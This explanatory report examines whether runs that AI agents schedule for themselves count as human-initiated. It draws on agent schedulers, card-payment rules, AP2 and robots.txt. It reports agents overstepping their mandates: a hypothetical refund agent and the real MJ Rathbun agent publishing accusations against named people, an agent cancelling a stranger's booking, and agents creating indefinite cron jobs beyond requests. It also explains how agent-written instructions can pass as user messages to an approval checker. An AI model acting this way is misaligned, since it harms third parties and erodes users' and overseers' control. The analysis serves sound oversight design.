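# Whether runs an AI agent schedules for itself count as human-initiated

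## What a self-scheduled run is, and why its starter is disputed

An AI agent is software built on a language model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, which are ordinary programs such as a mailbox, a web browser or a command line. A chatbot answers a message and stops, while an agent asked to get someone's money back can look up the order, write to the shop, read the answer and write again. In Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says the defining feature of agents is that they keep working after the human steps away to have a shower or go to sleep.

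A run is one period of activity by an agent, from the moment something starts it until it stops. Very little happens between runs. The agent remains as stored text (notes, past messages, files) and, in some systems, one or more triggers. A trigger is the stored time, interval or condition that starts a run, such as "every Monday at nine" or "when a new invoice arrives". Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, offers scheduled tasks that start at a clock time, on a call from another program or on an event in a code repository.

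Traditionally a person sets the trigger for an agent's run, but some agents now have tools for setting it themselves. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test environment that replays weeks of real events, an agent can list, create, change and delete its own triggers, and attach a note on what each one is for. A self-scheduled run is one whose trigger the agent created, whether or not a person asked for the run, allowed it or knew about it.

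Many unattended runs are not self-scheduled. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the "heartbeat" in OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent program. By default, the software prompts the agent every 30 minutes to read a checklist and raise anything that needs attention. OpenClaw's makers chose that interval, so the agent did not schedule the run. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) contrasts "self-scheduling", where an agent registers its own recurring job, with a setup where a supervising program decides when to start each agent and what work to give it. Neither setup requires a person to trigger each run manually.

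The dispute is over whether a self-scheduled run can still count as human-initiated, meaning that a person's decision started it. This is hard to settle because a person has usually said something to the agent before it schedules the run.

### Four cases

How much that person settled in advance varies a great deal. Four cases mark out the range:

- **Case A.** The user writes the task and fixes the time: "Every Friday at nine, summarize the week's sales."
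- **Case B.** The user asks for one reminder at 3 pm, and the agent creates the trigger.
- **Case C.** The user says "follow up as needed", and the agent picks both the time and the task of each later run.
- **Case D.** The agent schedules a run that no request touches on. After translating a letter for the user, say, it books a run for the next morning to search the user's bank statements for unused subscriptions.

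Case A is included for comparison, since the user sets everything that matters about the trigger. In case B the agent creates the trigger, but it only copies a time and task it was given. That copying can hardly be what people dispute. A user who types "every 2 hours" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is effectively in case A, even though the model turns those words into a stored schedule. The difference between B and C is more substantial, because in C the trigger's content comes from the model.

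Actual products often fall between these cases. Anthropic also lets a Claude Code user leave out the interval. The model then picks a delay of between one minute and one hour after each run, depending on what it found. The user still supplies the task, but if they leave that out too, Claude Code uses a built-in instruction from Anthropic. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for long-running agents, gives the agent tools to schedule its own work sessions and follow-up reminders. Such tools could be used in either case C or case D.

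The terms developers and researchers use do little to distinguish these cases. OpenAI's *Automations* (2026) calls Codex, the company's coding agent, "proactive" because it returns at a scheduled time instead of waiting for a question, but the examples, such as a review every Friday, are case A. *Simulating Human Cognition* (2026) calls an AI system's thinking "self-initiated" when a regular clock signal triggers it and there is no outside task. Both terms attribute the initiative to the machine, although in the Codex examples a person chose the task and the time.

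*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. An agent's behaviour is commanded when it serves an instruction to act now from someone with authority over the agent. It is proactive when there is no such instruction and the agent's own assessment of the situation cleared a threshold for acting. It is merely triggered when, as with a thermostat, a fixed trigger settles in advance whether, when and how to respond. If a timer only wakes the agent to assess the situation, the assessment settles those matters, and whatever the agent then does counts as proactive.

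By these definitions, a typical run in case C is self-initiated, with or without general permission. This follows from the definitions, not from evidence. Ferreira's paper is a theoretical preprint by an author at the company Wyrde AI and reports no experiments. But it shows that there may be options besides "a person started it" and "the agent started it", and that the presence of a timer is, by itself, little evidence of who started a run.

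### The refund example

This report uses an invented example of case C from here on. A user asks an agent to get a £180 refund from a shop and adds "follow up as needed". The agent writes to the shop. The shop hasn't replied by the end of that first run, so the agent creates a trigger for four hours later, with an instruction to check the mailbox. In the next run, the agent finds nothing new, writes a new instruction and sets another trigger. This continues every four hours for three weeks, making 126 runs in addition to the one the user's message started. No person reads the instructions between runs.

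In run 90, on day 15, the agent publishes a post accusing a shop employee, by name, of keeping the customer's money. The shop had already paid the refund to another card.

By that point ninety instructions separate the user's sentence from the post, and the model wrote every one of them.

The example has a real counterpart. An agent called MJ Rathbun wrote what The Decoder described as a defamatory article about Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the open-source plotting library Matplotlib, after the project rejected the agent's code. The agent kept running for six days after the article appeared. The person running it later came forward anonymously. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to create its own "cron" reminders (cron is a standard scheduling program) for checking mentions,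 finding projects and responding to issues. The operator gave "very little guidance" from day to day, although that remark deserves some caution because an anonymous operator has an obvious interest in seeming uninvolved. Still, the arrangement is close to the invented one, with a broad assignment, triggers that the agent writes, hardly any supervision, and a named person who is harmed.

### Two intuitions about run 90

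Many people will feel that everything in run 90 goes back to the user's sentence. Without "follow up as needed" there would have been no first trigger and so no ninetieth. The user also handed over the chasing so that the agent would act at times the user didn't have to think about. Someone who sets an alarm clock is still the person who set it after falling asleep. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, argues in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* that an agent's autonomy starts from the tasks, credentials, tools or access that a human provides. He says much of what looks like autonomy is agents "filling in the blanks we leave for them". Here, the user left the agent to decide how often to follow up, for how long and by what means.

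*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives some support to the same intuition by defining an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request for its services. In the paper's example, a chatbot asks a specialized medical agent a question, and the medical agent may ask clarifying questions of its own accord. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that this does not make the medical agent the user, because it did not initiate the original request. By this definition, the refund has a single user from the first message to run 126. However, someone can remain the user throughout without having started every run, so the definition only partly supports the intuition.

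Others will say that nobody decided on run 90. The user did not know it would happen, let alone what it would contain. The developer (the company or project that built the agent) wrote a scheduler but no accusation. The run happened at this hour with this task because of text from run 89, which built on text from run 88.

People who know how their agents work can share this view. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) reports interviews with ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, agents that serve as a friend or partner. One of them had mentioned in passing that she regretted never attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, her agent searched the school's website without being asked. She told the researchers that waking the agent "was programmed", but that what it did next was "something he decided at that moment". This was not strictly a self-scheduled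 run, because she had configured the routine that woke the agent. The search falls somewhere between cases C and D.

Her testimony is evidence of how such a run feels to its builder, and nine of the ten interviewees described their agents as romantic partners, which probably makes it easier to see a choice in a program's output. But the researchers found the same split between code and model when they read the code of twelve open-source agent projects. In those projects, code creates an occasion to act, such as a timer going off, and the model determines what to do with it. So the interviewee was right about where her own programming stopped, but it is harder to say whether "decided" is the right word for what came after.

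Each intuition fits the cases at one end of the range but not those at the other. If a run only has to trace back to some human act, then case D is human-initiated too, since somebody installed the agent and gave it access to the bank statements. It is hard to see what run would fail that test. If a person has to decide on the run when it happens, then case B fails, because nobody decides anything at 3 pm. Yet a reminder that someone explicitly asked for is about as clear an example of a human start as there is. Case C causes most of the difficulty because it has the human sentence that D lacks but not the human choice of time and task that B has.

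### Starting, authorizing and answering for a run

The dispute also arises partly because "was that the user's doing?" can be a question about who started the run (initiation), whether the run was within what someone had permitted (authorization), or who answers for the harm (responsibility). Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others.

A person can start a run without authorizing what the agent does in it. *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes a case involving Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, who was using an OpenClaw agent to book popular classes. He was fourth on a waiting list and asked the agent whether he could move up. The agent tested whether it could cancel someone else's reservation, and the test removed the member in first place. Bird told the agent to undo this, but it could not. Bird's question started the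 run, not a timer, but he had not asked the agent to remove anyone.

Ferreira holds that the reverse also occurs, since a standing rule from last month "authorizes but does not command". If a user has told an agent to look after their travel, a rebooking at midnight may be fully within that permission even though nobody ordered it. Ferreira treats responsibility as a separate question. In his view, a permission makes the person who gave it responsible for as long as it stands. Where no such permission exists, he holds the agent's owner responsible, who keeps it running and can shut it down.

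Security engineers have a practical reason to distinguish initiating an action from authorizing it. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *Artificial Id* that many permission systems assume an important action traces back either to a user's request or to conventional software carrying one out. An agent working under a standing permission weakens that assumption. It may hold the user's password, but this doesn't show that the user allowed a particular act. Shkolnikov proposes that systems establish which agent initiated the action, what authority the user had delegated to it, and which part of that authority covered what it tried to do. This is an independent researcher's design argument, and he lists the loss of such a trail among the risks his own experiment did not test. The distinction is still sound, and in run 90 it has to be applied to each action separately. The user may well have authorized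 a look at the mailbox on day 15 without authorizing a public accusation, and both happened in that run.

A finding that no person started run 90 would not settle who is responsible for the harm. Joanna Smykowski, a New York attorney, told Live Science that she doesn't think a company can avoid responsibility by saying that the AI acted on its own. If the user was found to have started the run, that would not make the user, who never saw the post, responsible for all of the harm either.

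Still, who initiated a run matters in its own right. Some safety claims rest on the idea that a system acts only when someone asks it to, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang consider agents that act only when invoked well suited to high-stakes work. Whether a system with 126 unattended runs acts only when asked depends on whether the user's one sentence counts as a request for them. If permission rules are more lenient with a user's own requests than with a program's, run 90 has to be classified as one or the other. Anyone working out liability for the accusation will also want to know whose act it was.

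## How an agent's decision becomes a later run

Run 90 of the refund example began because a clock reached a time the model had stored four hours earlier. A few steps lead from the user's sentence to that stored time, and at each step a person, a company or the model decides something about the later run. Claude Code is a good example for following these steps because Anthropic documents its scheduler down to the individual tools the model calls.

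### From a request to a stored trigger

Suppose a programmer types `/loop 5m check the deploy` to have Claude Code check a software release in progress every five minutes. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, Claude converts the interval into a cron expression (five fields for the minute, hour, day, month and weekday), stores the job and tells the user how often it will run. It stores the job with the CronCreate tool, which takes the cron expression, the instruction, and whether the job recurs or runs once. This is effectively case A, and the model's part is mostly clerical, though it has some discretion. Cron has no tidy way to express "every 7 minutes", so Claude rounds to the nearest interval that fits and reports what it picked.

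If the programmer types only `/loop check the deploy`, the model sets each delay itself by calling another tool, ScheduleWakeup, at the end of a run. Anthropic's *Tools reference* tells users that "you don't call it directly". The model picks short waits while a build is finishing and longer ones when nothing is pending, and it prints the delay and its reason.

If the programmer leaves out the task as well, the model gets Anthropic's built-in instruction to continue unfinished work from the conversation, look after the current pull request (a proposed code change awaiting review), and, if there is nothing else to do, hunt for bugs or tidy up. Users can replace this default with their own in a `loop.md` file. Edits to that file take effect at the next run, so a loop's task can change while its trigger stays the same.

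| What the user types | Who wrote the task | Who picks the next time |
|---|---|---|
| `/loop 5m check the deploy` | The user | The user |
| `/loop check the deploy` | The user | The model, after each run |
| `/loop 15m` | Anthropic, or the user in `loop.md` | The user |
| `/loop` | Anthropic, or the user in `loop.md` | The model, after each run |

The refund example fits none of these rows because the model also wrote the task. CronCreate allows this because it stores whatever instruction the model passes to it. The refund agent could end each run by scheduling a one-off job for four hours later, with a new instruction. Claude Code's recurring jobs expire after seven days, but a chain of one-off jobs, each created by the run before it, would apparently never reach that limit while the session stayed open.

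Claude Code can create the trigger without asking the user. In manual mode, it asks before the model runs most shell commands or edits a file, but Anthropic lists both CronCreate and ScheduleWakeup as needing no permission. Anthropic is much more cautious about triggers outside its own scheduler. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second model, instead of the user, approves or blocks risky actions. The mode's default rules block the agent from installing cron jobs on the computer itself, which Anthropic groups with planting login keys as ways of weakening security. A plausible reason is that the built-in jobs run only while Claude Code is open and appear in a list the user can check, whereas a job in the operating system can keep running unnoticed after the agent stops.

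Even when a person has specified everything, the stored instruction may not be in that person's words. Docker's *Scheduler Tool* documents a scheduler for agents that run on Docker's software. In one example, someone configures an agent with the line "Every 15 minutes, run git fetch and tell me if origin/main moved". (The command checks whether colleagues have added new code.) The agent then calls the scheduling tool with the instruction "Run git fetch and report if origin/main moved". The interval correctly goes into a separate field, but "tell me" becomes "report", so the stored text no longer includes the recipient. This causes no problem here because only one person is there to receive the report, but an agent that can also send mail and post in public could send it to the wrong people.

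### The clock and the new run

Once the trigger exists, ordinary code starts the run. Claude Code's scheduler checks every second for jobs that are due and queues them until the model has finished its current task. If a job comes due several times during one long task, it runs only once afterwards. Anthropic also shifts start times so that thousands of users' jobs don't all reach its servers at once, so an hourly job set for 9:00 may start as late as 9:30. These choices by the developer affect when a job runs but not its purpose.

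One of Anthropic's defaults can create a run that neither the user nor the model asked for. When the model sets its own intervals, it is supposed to end each run by either choosing the next delay or stopping the loop. If it does neither, Claude Code schedules one more run about 20 minutes later, and ends the loop if that run doesn't reschedule either. This extra run is not strictly self-scheduled, since the agent did not create the trigger, and the only decision behind it seems to be Anthropic's.

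The context available to a new run depends on where it takes place. A `/loop` run continues the same conversation, with the user's earlier messages still there. Other systems start a new conversation. According to *Agents of Chaos*, OpenClaw's cron jobs can run in an isolated session, apart from the main conversation, and can use a different model, so the model that reads the instruction may not be the one that wrote it. In an isolated session, the agent has only the stored instruction unless it also looks at its notes or files.

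Schedulers also differ in how they tie a run's access to a person. A `/loop` run inherits the permissions of the session it belongs to. In Archestra, a platform for running agents inside a company, a scheduled task always runs under the permissions of the user who created it. If a colleague wants to follow up on one of those runs, Archestra copies the messages into a new chat, which runs under the colleague's permissions. According to Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks*, written for developers who build agents on Cloudflare's network, scheduled tasks can do anything "a request or message from a user can".

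Archestra's rule is good for security, because a run can never access more than its creator could, but it isn't much help in identifying who started a run. If an agent created a task while working for a user, the task would presumably count as the user's and run with the user's access. For run 90, we would then know whose account published the post, but not whose idea it was.

### The agent's words in the user's place

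A language model retains nothing between calls. For each call, the surrounding software sends it a text divided into labelled parts, such as the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and tool results. The labels matter because developers train models to act on what the user says and to treat tool results as information. If a web page contains the words "forward all invoices to this address", the model should not obey, though it may well obey if the user types the same sentence.

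When a trigger fires, the software has to give the stored instruction one of these labels. In Claude Code, it joins the user's messages. The evidence is in Anthropic's reference for developers who build on the product. A program that interrupts Claude gets back a list of the user messages still in the queue, and Anthropic warns that this list can include messages the program never sent, such as triggers from scheduled tasks.

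This is harmless when the user wrote the instruction, but when the agent wrote it, the agent's own earlier text appears where the user's messages normally do. For example, run 89 might end with the model writing "The shop is ignoring us, so find another way to put pressure on them". Run 90 would then open with that sentence in the same position as the user's original request for a refund, so the position wouldn't show which of the two the user wrote.

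Anthropic has described the same effect in Claude Code, where an agent can hand part of its work to a second agent, called a subagent. In auto mode, a model checks risky actions against what the user asked for. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic deliberately hides the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. This design relies on the user's messages coming from the user. Inside a subagent, however, the first agent's instruction "is the user message, so tasks look fully authorized", Anthropic writes. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction at the handover, while it is still recognizable as an agent's choice.

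Anthropic was writing about one agent instructing another, so extending this to an agent that schedules its own later run is an inference. Still, the two cases look similar. A model writes an instruction, the software delivers it as a user message, and anything that judges the run by that message alone will mistake it for the user's wish. For a scheduled run, the handover happens when the agent creates the trigger.

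The strength of the effect should depend on what else is in the agent's context. In a `/loop` run, the user's original request and the call to CronCreate both remain in the conversation, at least until it grows so long that the software condenses it. A careful checker could compare them and see that the call goes further than the request. In an isolated session, the checker can't make that comparison. So the worry applies less to Claude Code's in-session loops than to agents that start each run without the earlier conversation, as the refund agent might.

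Claude Code does place one limit on scheduled instructions, which can run only the skills that the model may invoke on its own. A skill is a packaged set of instructions that users can call by typing a slash and its name, and some skills are for users only. If the stored text names a user-only skill, or a built-in command such as `/permissions`, the model receives it as plain text and the command does not execute.

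The restriction is probably meant to stop an agent from getting around its own limits. If a firing counted as the user typing, an agent could store a command reserved for the user and have the scheduler carry it out an hour later. But the restriction is broader than that purpose needs, because it also applies when the user typed both the instruction and the interval. For example, `/loop 20m /clear` doesn't clear anything even when a person types it. In this respect Anthropic treats case A (the user fixes task and time) like case C (the agent picks both). This is more a cautious engineering rule than a theory of who started the run, but it shows that a product can give a scheduled instruction the user's place in the conversation while denying it some of the user's powers.

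When a schedule is due, Docker's scheduler passes the instruction to the agent through the same mechanism it uses to report that a background job has finished. The agent then decides how to act, with its normal tools and permissions. This makes the message more like a notification than a new order, although it is still phrased as an order and the model may well read it as one.

### One stored instruction or ninety rewritten ones

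The account so far applies whether the stored instruction stays the same at every run or changes each time. The difference matters a great deal over a long chain of runs.

In Cloudflare's example of the first kind, a function checks an external service for updates, then schedules its own next run with exactly the data it received. In another example, a function retries a failed task, adding one to a counter each time and giving up at a set maximum. Each run creates the trigger for the next, as in the refund example, but here ordinary code copies the data, so every run gets the same data apart from any counter.

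The refund agent writes a new instruction every time, and some working systems do something similar. In their review of twelve agent projects, Feng and colleagues describe a companion called pulse that saves a short note after a heartbeat, even if the model chose to rest, and supplies the note to later heartbeats. Each run then starts partly from what earlier runs wrote about themselves.

An illustrative calculation shows what can happen. Suppose the user had added a limit to the request, such as "write only to the shop". Suppose also that the model keeps this limit with probability 0.98 each time it writes the next instruction, independently of the other times, and that a limit once lost never returns. The chance that the limit survives *n* rewrites is then 0.98ⁿ. For the 90 instructions between the user's sentence and run 90:

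0.98⁹⁰ ≈ 0.16

A model that writes each instruction correctly 98% of the time has about a one in six chance of still observing the limit at run 90, on day 15. The chance falls below one half at the 35th instruction, on day six. If the model had written the instruction once and the software had reused it, the chance would be 98% at every run. To have a 90% chance of keeping the limit through 90 rewrites, the model would have to get each one right about 99.88% of the time.

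The 0.98 is invented, and the assumption that the steps are independent is doubtful. A model that has copied a phrase faithfully fifty times will probably copy it again, which would make long chains safer than the formula implies. An agent that rereads the user's original message can also recover what an earlier rewrite dropped. But the formula covers only losses, and rewriting can also add things. The harm in run 90 required an addition, since nobody had asked for a public post. I would not rely on the exact figure, but despite these objections, reliability that sounds high for a single step can be poor over ninety steps.

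Two remedies follow fairly directly. The software can attach the user's original sentence, unaltered, to every later run, so that it appears alongside each rewrite. Or the developer can put the limit in code, where the model's rewriting can't change it. Feng and colleagues found some limits set in code and others set only by instruction in the projects they read. An assistant called Sentient has code that holds back notifications during quiet hours, and a limit of this kind is as firm at run 90 as at run 1. Another, GAIA, only instructs the model to stop quietly if a background run has started by mistake. No code enforces this, so the limit depends on the model following the instruction each time.

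### What the records keep about origin

Someone investigating run 90 would want to know who started it, and some systems keep a field for this. x1agent's *Sessions and the scheduler*, the documentation of a small agent platform, describes a "triggered_by" field in the record of every run. Its value is "user" if someone clicked a button or called the program directly, and the record then includes that person's ID. If the run started at a scheduled time, the value is "scheduler" and the user ID is left empty. According to the documentation, the field exists so that the interface can show who fired the run.

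This works well for distinguishing runs started by a person's click from runs started by a timer. But it would not distinguish three of the cases that people most want to tell apart. The weekly sales summary in case A, where a person decided everything, would be recorded as "scheduler" with no user, and so would the accusation in run 90 and the unrequested search of bank statements in case D. The record identifies only the immediate trigger and omits the earlier steps, including who set the schedule and who wrote the instruction.

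The trigger's record does not necessarily fill the gap. Cloudflare's record holds an ID, the function to call, the data to pass to it, the time of the next run and the type of schedule, but no separate field for who asked for the run. Developers can add a user's ID to the data, as Cloudflare does in an example that sends people a daily digest. That ID identifies the person the run is for, who may not be the one who chose it. In case D, the agent would also be working for the user.

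Archestra keeps the full conversation of every run. With a similar log for the refund agent, an investigator could open run 89, find the call that created the next trigger, and read the instruction the model wrote. They could then do the same for run 88 and so on, back to the user's sentence, but this would be laborious. It would be easier if each trigger stored the ID of the run or message that created it and whether a person or a model wrote the instruction. Both facts would be easy to record when the trigger is created, because the software already has them, but they are hard to reconstruct later.

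### How often agents schedule runs unprompted

Agents can do all of this, but how often they do it is a separate question. *Agents of Chaos* has some evidence from a two-week exercise in early 2026, in which twenty researchers tried to provoke failures in a group of OpenClaw agents. Some agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and others on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

People started most of what the agents in *Agents of Chaos* did, although the agents could have scheduled work for themselves. An agent setting up an email account, for example, could have written the remaining steps into its heartbeat checklist or a cron job and worked through them without further help. The researchers were surprised that the agents did this very rarely, if at all. The agents asked their operators for detailed instructions instead. This was true even of Ash, an agent instructed to act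 autonomously.

Technical faults may be part of the explanation. Scheduled jobs frequently failed to fire, and some agents had no working cron jobs for the first few days. Often a person had to notice the failure and restart the job, or tell the agent to check its email. On 10 February the researchers installed a newer version of OpenClaw, which fixed some of the problems, but they still saw no scheduling of this kind without explicit instructions. That later observation is more informative, but it covers a short period, and "rarely" is an impression from an exploratory study, not a measured rate. Newer models may also schedule more readily.

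The same study is less reassuring about requests that only hint at continuing work. A researcher who was not Ash's owner asked it to put a timestamp in a file and then monitor the file for staleness. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. In another test, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to keep replying to each other. The exchange lasted at least nine days. To keep it going, Flux created a cron job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely, though the researcher had asked only for a conversation.

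On this evidence, the agents seldom came up with their own reasons to run again, but they readily created open-ended triggers once somebody had given them a reason. This behaviour matches case C, and case D looks rare by comparison. MJ Rathbun fits the pattern too, since its operator reported having told it to create its own reminders.

The developer's settings also affect how often later runs occur. Feng and colleagues found that GAIA acts on its own only for explicit reminders and tasks it is already tracking, not for intentions the user merely mentions. If a user says in passing that they ought to chase a refund, GAIA does not follow up on its own. Letta Code, another project they examined, uses later turns to follow up on unfinished work. A later turn might therefore pick up a refund request that was still open when the conversation ended, whether or not the user had said anything about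 following up.

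## Tests for whether a person started the run

Someone who says that the user started run 90, in which the refund agent accused a shop employee by name, is looking at a sentence the user typed 15 days earlier. Someone who denies it is looking at a timer. Neither has a fact wrong, but they are using different tests for what it takes to start a run. Most of what people appeal to comes down to four:

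- **Last trigger.** Was the event that fired the run a human act, such as typing a message or clicking a button?
- **Trace back.** Does any human instruction lie upstream of the run?
- **Specification.** Did a person fix this run's task, time and limits?
- **Live decision.** Did a person decide on this run near the time it happened?

| Test | A: weekly sales summary | B: 3 pm reminder | C: "follow up as needed" | D: unrequested search of bank statements |
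|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last trigger | No, a clock | No, a clock | No, a clock | No, a clock |
| Trace back | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specification | Task and time, but no end date | Yes | The goal, but not the steps, times or limits | No |
| Live decision | No | No | No | No |

Only the specification test gives different answers for different cases in the row. The other tests each give one answer for all of them, although their answers differ from one another on other examples.

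### Where each test fails

The last-trigger test is the easiest to apply because it needs only a log entry like x1agent's. But it gives the wrong result for an alarm clock. We wouldn't say that a clock set for seven rang on its own initiative, yet the test counts it as self-starting because the event that made it ring was the clock reaching seven, not the sleeper setting it.

The last-trigger test can also count a run as human-started when it shouldn't. Suppose an agent runs whenever an invoice arrives, and a bookkeeper at a supplier sends one. Sending it is a human act, so under this test she started the run, even though she has never heard of the agent. We could exclude her by requiring that the person meant to start the run, but then the test would depend on a person's decision rather than on the event that triggered the run.

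Trace back classifies every agent run as human-initiated, including case D. Even the runs of an agent that ignored all its instructions would pass, because somebody installed the agent.

A narrower version would count only instructions that asked for or allowed the later run. This excludes case D and keeps case C, which seems about right, but it tests whether the user authorized the run rather than who started it. Claude Code has a similar rule for a bare `/loop`, where the user gives neither task nor interval. Irreversible actions, such as deleting files, can go ahead only if they continue something the conversation already authorized. Such a rule works well when the user wrote the relevant part of the conversation, but less well in a chain like the refund agent's, where the model wrote nearly all of the instructions and the software may present them as the user's.

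A person can specify a run more or less fully. "Check the mailbox every four hours until Friday and forward me any reply" specifies almost everything. "Chase the shop until they pay" specifies a goal and a stopping point, and "follow up as needed" specifies less than that. There is no obvious place to draw a line between them. Different people can also specify different parts of a run. With `/loop 15m`, the user sets the interval, but Anthropic's staff wrote the task. Anyone using the test therefore has to say whose specification counts.

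One way to make the test usable is to ask what a stranger who had read only the user's words could predict about the run. For run 90, the stranger would expect the agent to check the mailbox and perhaps email the shop again, but could not predict the hour and would not expect a public accusation. The test can therefore be used to grade each act within a run separately, which is hard to do with the other tests. Its weakness here is that people leave out limits they take for granted, and few people asking for a refund would think to tell the agent not to denounce the staff.

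The live-decision test wrongly excludes runs that a user scheduled. Someone who schedules a summary for every Friday has decided on all the Fridays at once so that they don't have to decide again. "Near the time" is also vague. A reminder for 3 pm would pass if the user asked for it at 2:58 but fail if they asked at breakfast.

Still, a live decision has the advantage of letting the person use current information. By day 15 the shop had already paid the £180 to another card. A user who had to decide on run 90 that morning might have checked their statements first, if they didn't just click to approve without thinking.

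Before agents could schedule their own runs, banks, websites and courts were classifying actions that people arrange in advance. Their rules are examples of these tests in use.

### Card payments

When a customer lets a shop keep their card details, the shop can charge the card later without the customer present. Visa's *Credentialed Transactions Developer Guide* divides payments involving stored cards into customer-initiated transactions, in which the customer "actively participates", for example at an online checkout, and merchant-initiated transactions, which go through "without the customer's active involvement". Every series of transactions has to begin with a customer-initiated one.

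Initiating a payment therefore means taking part in it when it is made, which is the live-decision test. On this wording, a monthly subscription charge is merchant-initiated even if the customer agreed to the exact amount and date.

A merchant-initiated charge still has the customer's consent. Visa's *Improving Authorization Management for Transactions with Stored Credentials* (2017) describes the growth of payments that rest on a cardholder's "consent for future use", and Mastercard's *Cardholder and Merchant Initiated Payments* allows later merchant-initiated charges where the merchant has an agreement with the payer. The customer authorizes the whole series but initiates only the first payment. Ferreira and Shkolnikov apply the same distinction between starting and authorizing to agents, and the card industry has used it for years.

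The label mainly serves to inform the card issuer. Mastercard tells merchants that the label gives issuers a clearer view of risk and raises approval rates. Visa's *Support for Merchant Initiated Transactions and Credential on File* promises higher approval rates if merchants follow its rules for charges that follow an initial cardholder-initiated one. Presumably an unattended charge looks less suspicious when the issuer can connect it to a payment the customer took part in.

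For case C, the user's message about the refund would be the initiating event, and the 126 later runs would be follow-ons that the user authorized, at least in part, but did not initiate. Every Friday's run in case A would also be a follow-on of this kind. An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't treat the user as present for the later runs but still requires a link back to the moment when they were.

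The analogy fails because the refund agent is on the user's side. A merchant is a separate business on the opposite side of the sale, so calling a charge merchant-initiated identifies someone who can answer for it if it is wrong. Neither of the two card labels fits an agent that acts for the customer while the customer is away.

### Payments by agents

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in September 2025, is meant to fill that gap. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two modes. When a human is present, the user sees the finished basket and approves it and the payment. Otherwise, the user approves constraints in advance, and the agent later assembles and approves a basket. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100.

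A purchase in the user's absence goes as follows:

1. The agent repeats back what it understands it should buy and drafts the constraints.
2. The user reads them on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls and no language model can alter, and confirms, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface signs the constraints with the user's cryptographic key. This produces an "open mandate", which also contains the agent's public key so that no other agent can use it.
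4. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a "closed mandate" for that exact basket with its own key and sends the merchant both documents.
5. The merchant's software, again ordinary code, checks the basket against each constraint.

If the merchant isn't sure the order meets the user's needs, it can make the user come back and confirm, which turns the purchase into one with a human present. AP2 also recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

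AP2's documentation uses "initiate" for both the user and the agent. In both modes, the user "initiates shopping" at the start of the sequence, but the documentation explains the need for a protocol by citing cases where an autonomous agent "initiates a payment". These statements are compatible if the person starts the task and the agent starts the payment within it. The same distinction probably describes case C better than either intuition about run 90 does alone, since the user started the pursuit of the refund and the agent started the run.

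In a dispute, the signatures are evidence that the user approved the specific constraints and the agent approved the specific basket. AP2 leaves it to the payment networks to settle liability using this evidence. AP2 also lets the company providing the agent sign with its own key, which makes the evidence a little weaker because it relies on the company's word that the user approved.

In this system, a merchant's code could not check "follow up as needed", so the agent would have to turn the phrase into something like "write only to the shop, at most once a day, until the 30th" and show it to the user. That would bring case C much closer to case B. The user's instructions and the model's would also carry different signatures, which would help when a model's instruction ends up in the user's place in the conversation.

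This may not extend far beyond shopping, because code that can check a price against a ceiling can't check whether an email follows the instruction "be firm but fair". A constraint on recipients would have stopped the public post in run 90, but not an abusive letter to the shop.

### Fetching web pages

Website owners can publish a file, robots.txt, that lists pages automatic visitors should leave alone, though compliance is voluntary. In its crawler documentation, OpenAI applies the file to GPTBot, which collects pages that may go into training its models. Another program, ChatGPT-User, may visit a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question, and because such visits are "initiated by a user, robots.txt rules may not apply". Google says its user-triggered fetchers also generally ignore the file, because a user requested the fetch.

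According to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*, OpenAI's documentation used to say that robots.txt applied to ChatGPT-User as well, and OpenAI justified removing that wording by saying that users initiate the agent's requests.

In OpenAI's example, a person asks a question, which is close to a live decision. Google's "user-triggered" category is wider. A 2025 edition of Google's list includes Feedfetcher, which retrieves news feeds. Feed readers usually check a feed repeatedly after someone subscribes once. If Feedfetcher does the same, the category covers fetches that nobody requested at the time, and Google's test is closer to trace back, or to specification with the time left out.

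PPC Land's *Google-Agent joins the crawler list as AI browsing gets an official identity* reports that Google has put Google-Agent, which identifies its AI browsing, in the same class. The outlet says the exemption applies because a human user, rather than an autonomous system, explicitly makes the request, a distinction that is unclear in case C.

Card issuers mostly use the label to assess risk. On the web, it removes a restriction that protects a website owner who had no part in the conversation. The company that benefits from the exemption also decides when it applies. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had explicitly listed it in robots.txt. Companies differ in whether they use the exemption. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, says its user fetcher generally ignores robots.txt, while Anthropic states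 that all three of its bots respect it.

If the refund agent visits the shop's order page in each of its self-scheduled runs, one sentence from the user exempts 126 visits under trace back. Ten thousand such users would account for 1.26 million. A good reason for exempting a person's own request is that people only want so many pages in a day, so their visits resemble ordinary browsing. A timer removes that limit and makes the traffic to the website more like a crawler's. The same is true of the fixed timetable in case A.

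OpenAI's crawler documentation doesn't cover scheduled tasks, so it's unclear which label those visits get. The reason for the exemption supports a live-decision test, or at least a cap on how many visits one request can cover, though a trace-back test is more convenient for the companies.

### Who makes a scheduled recording

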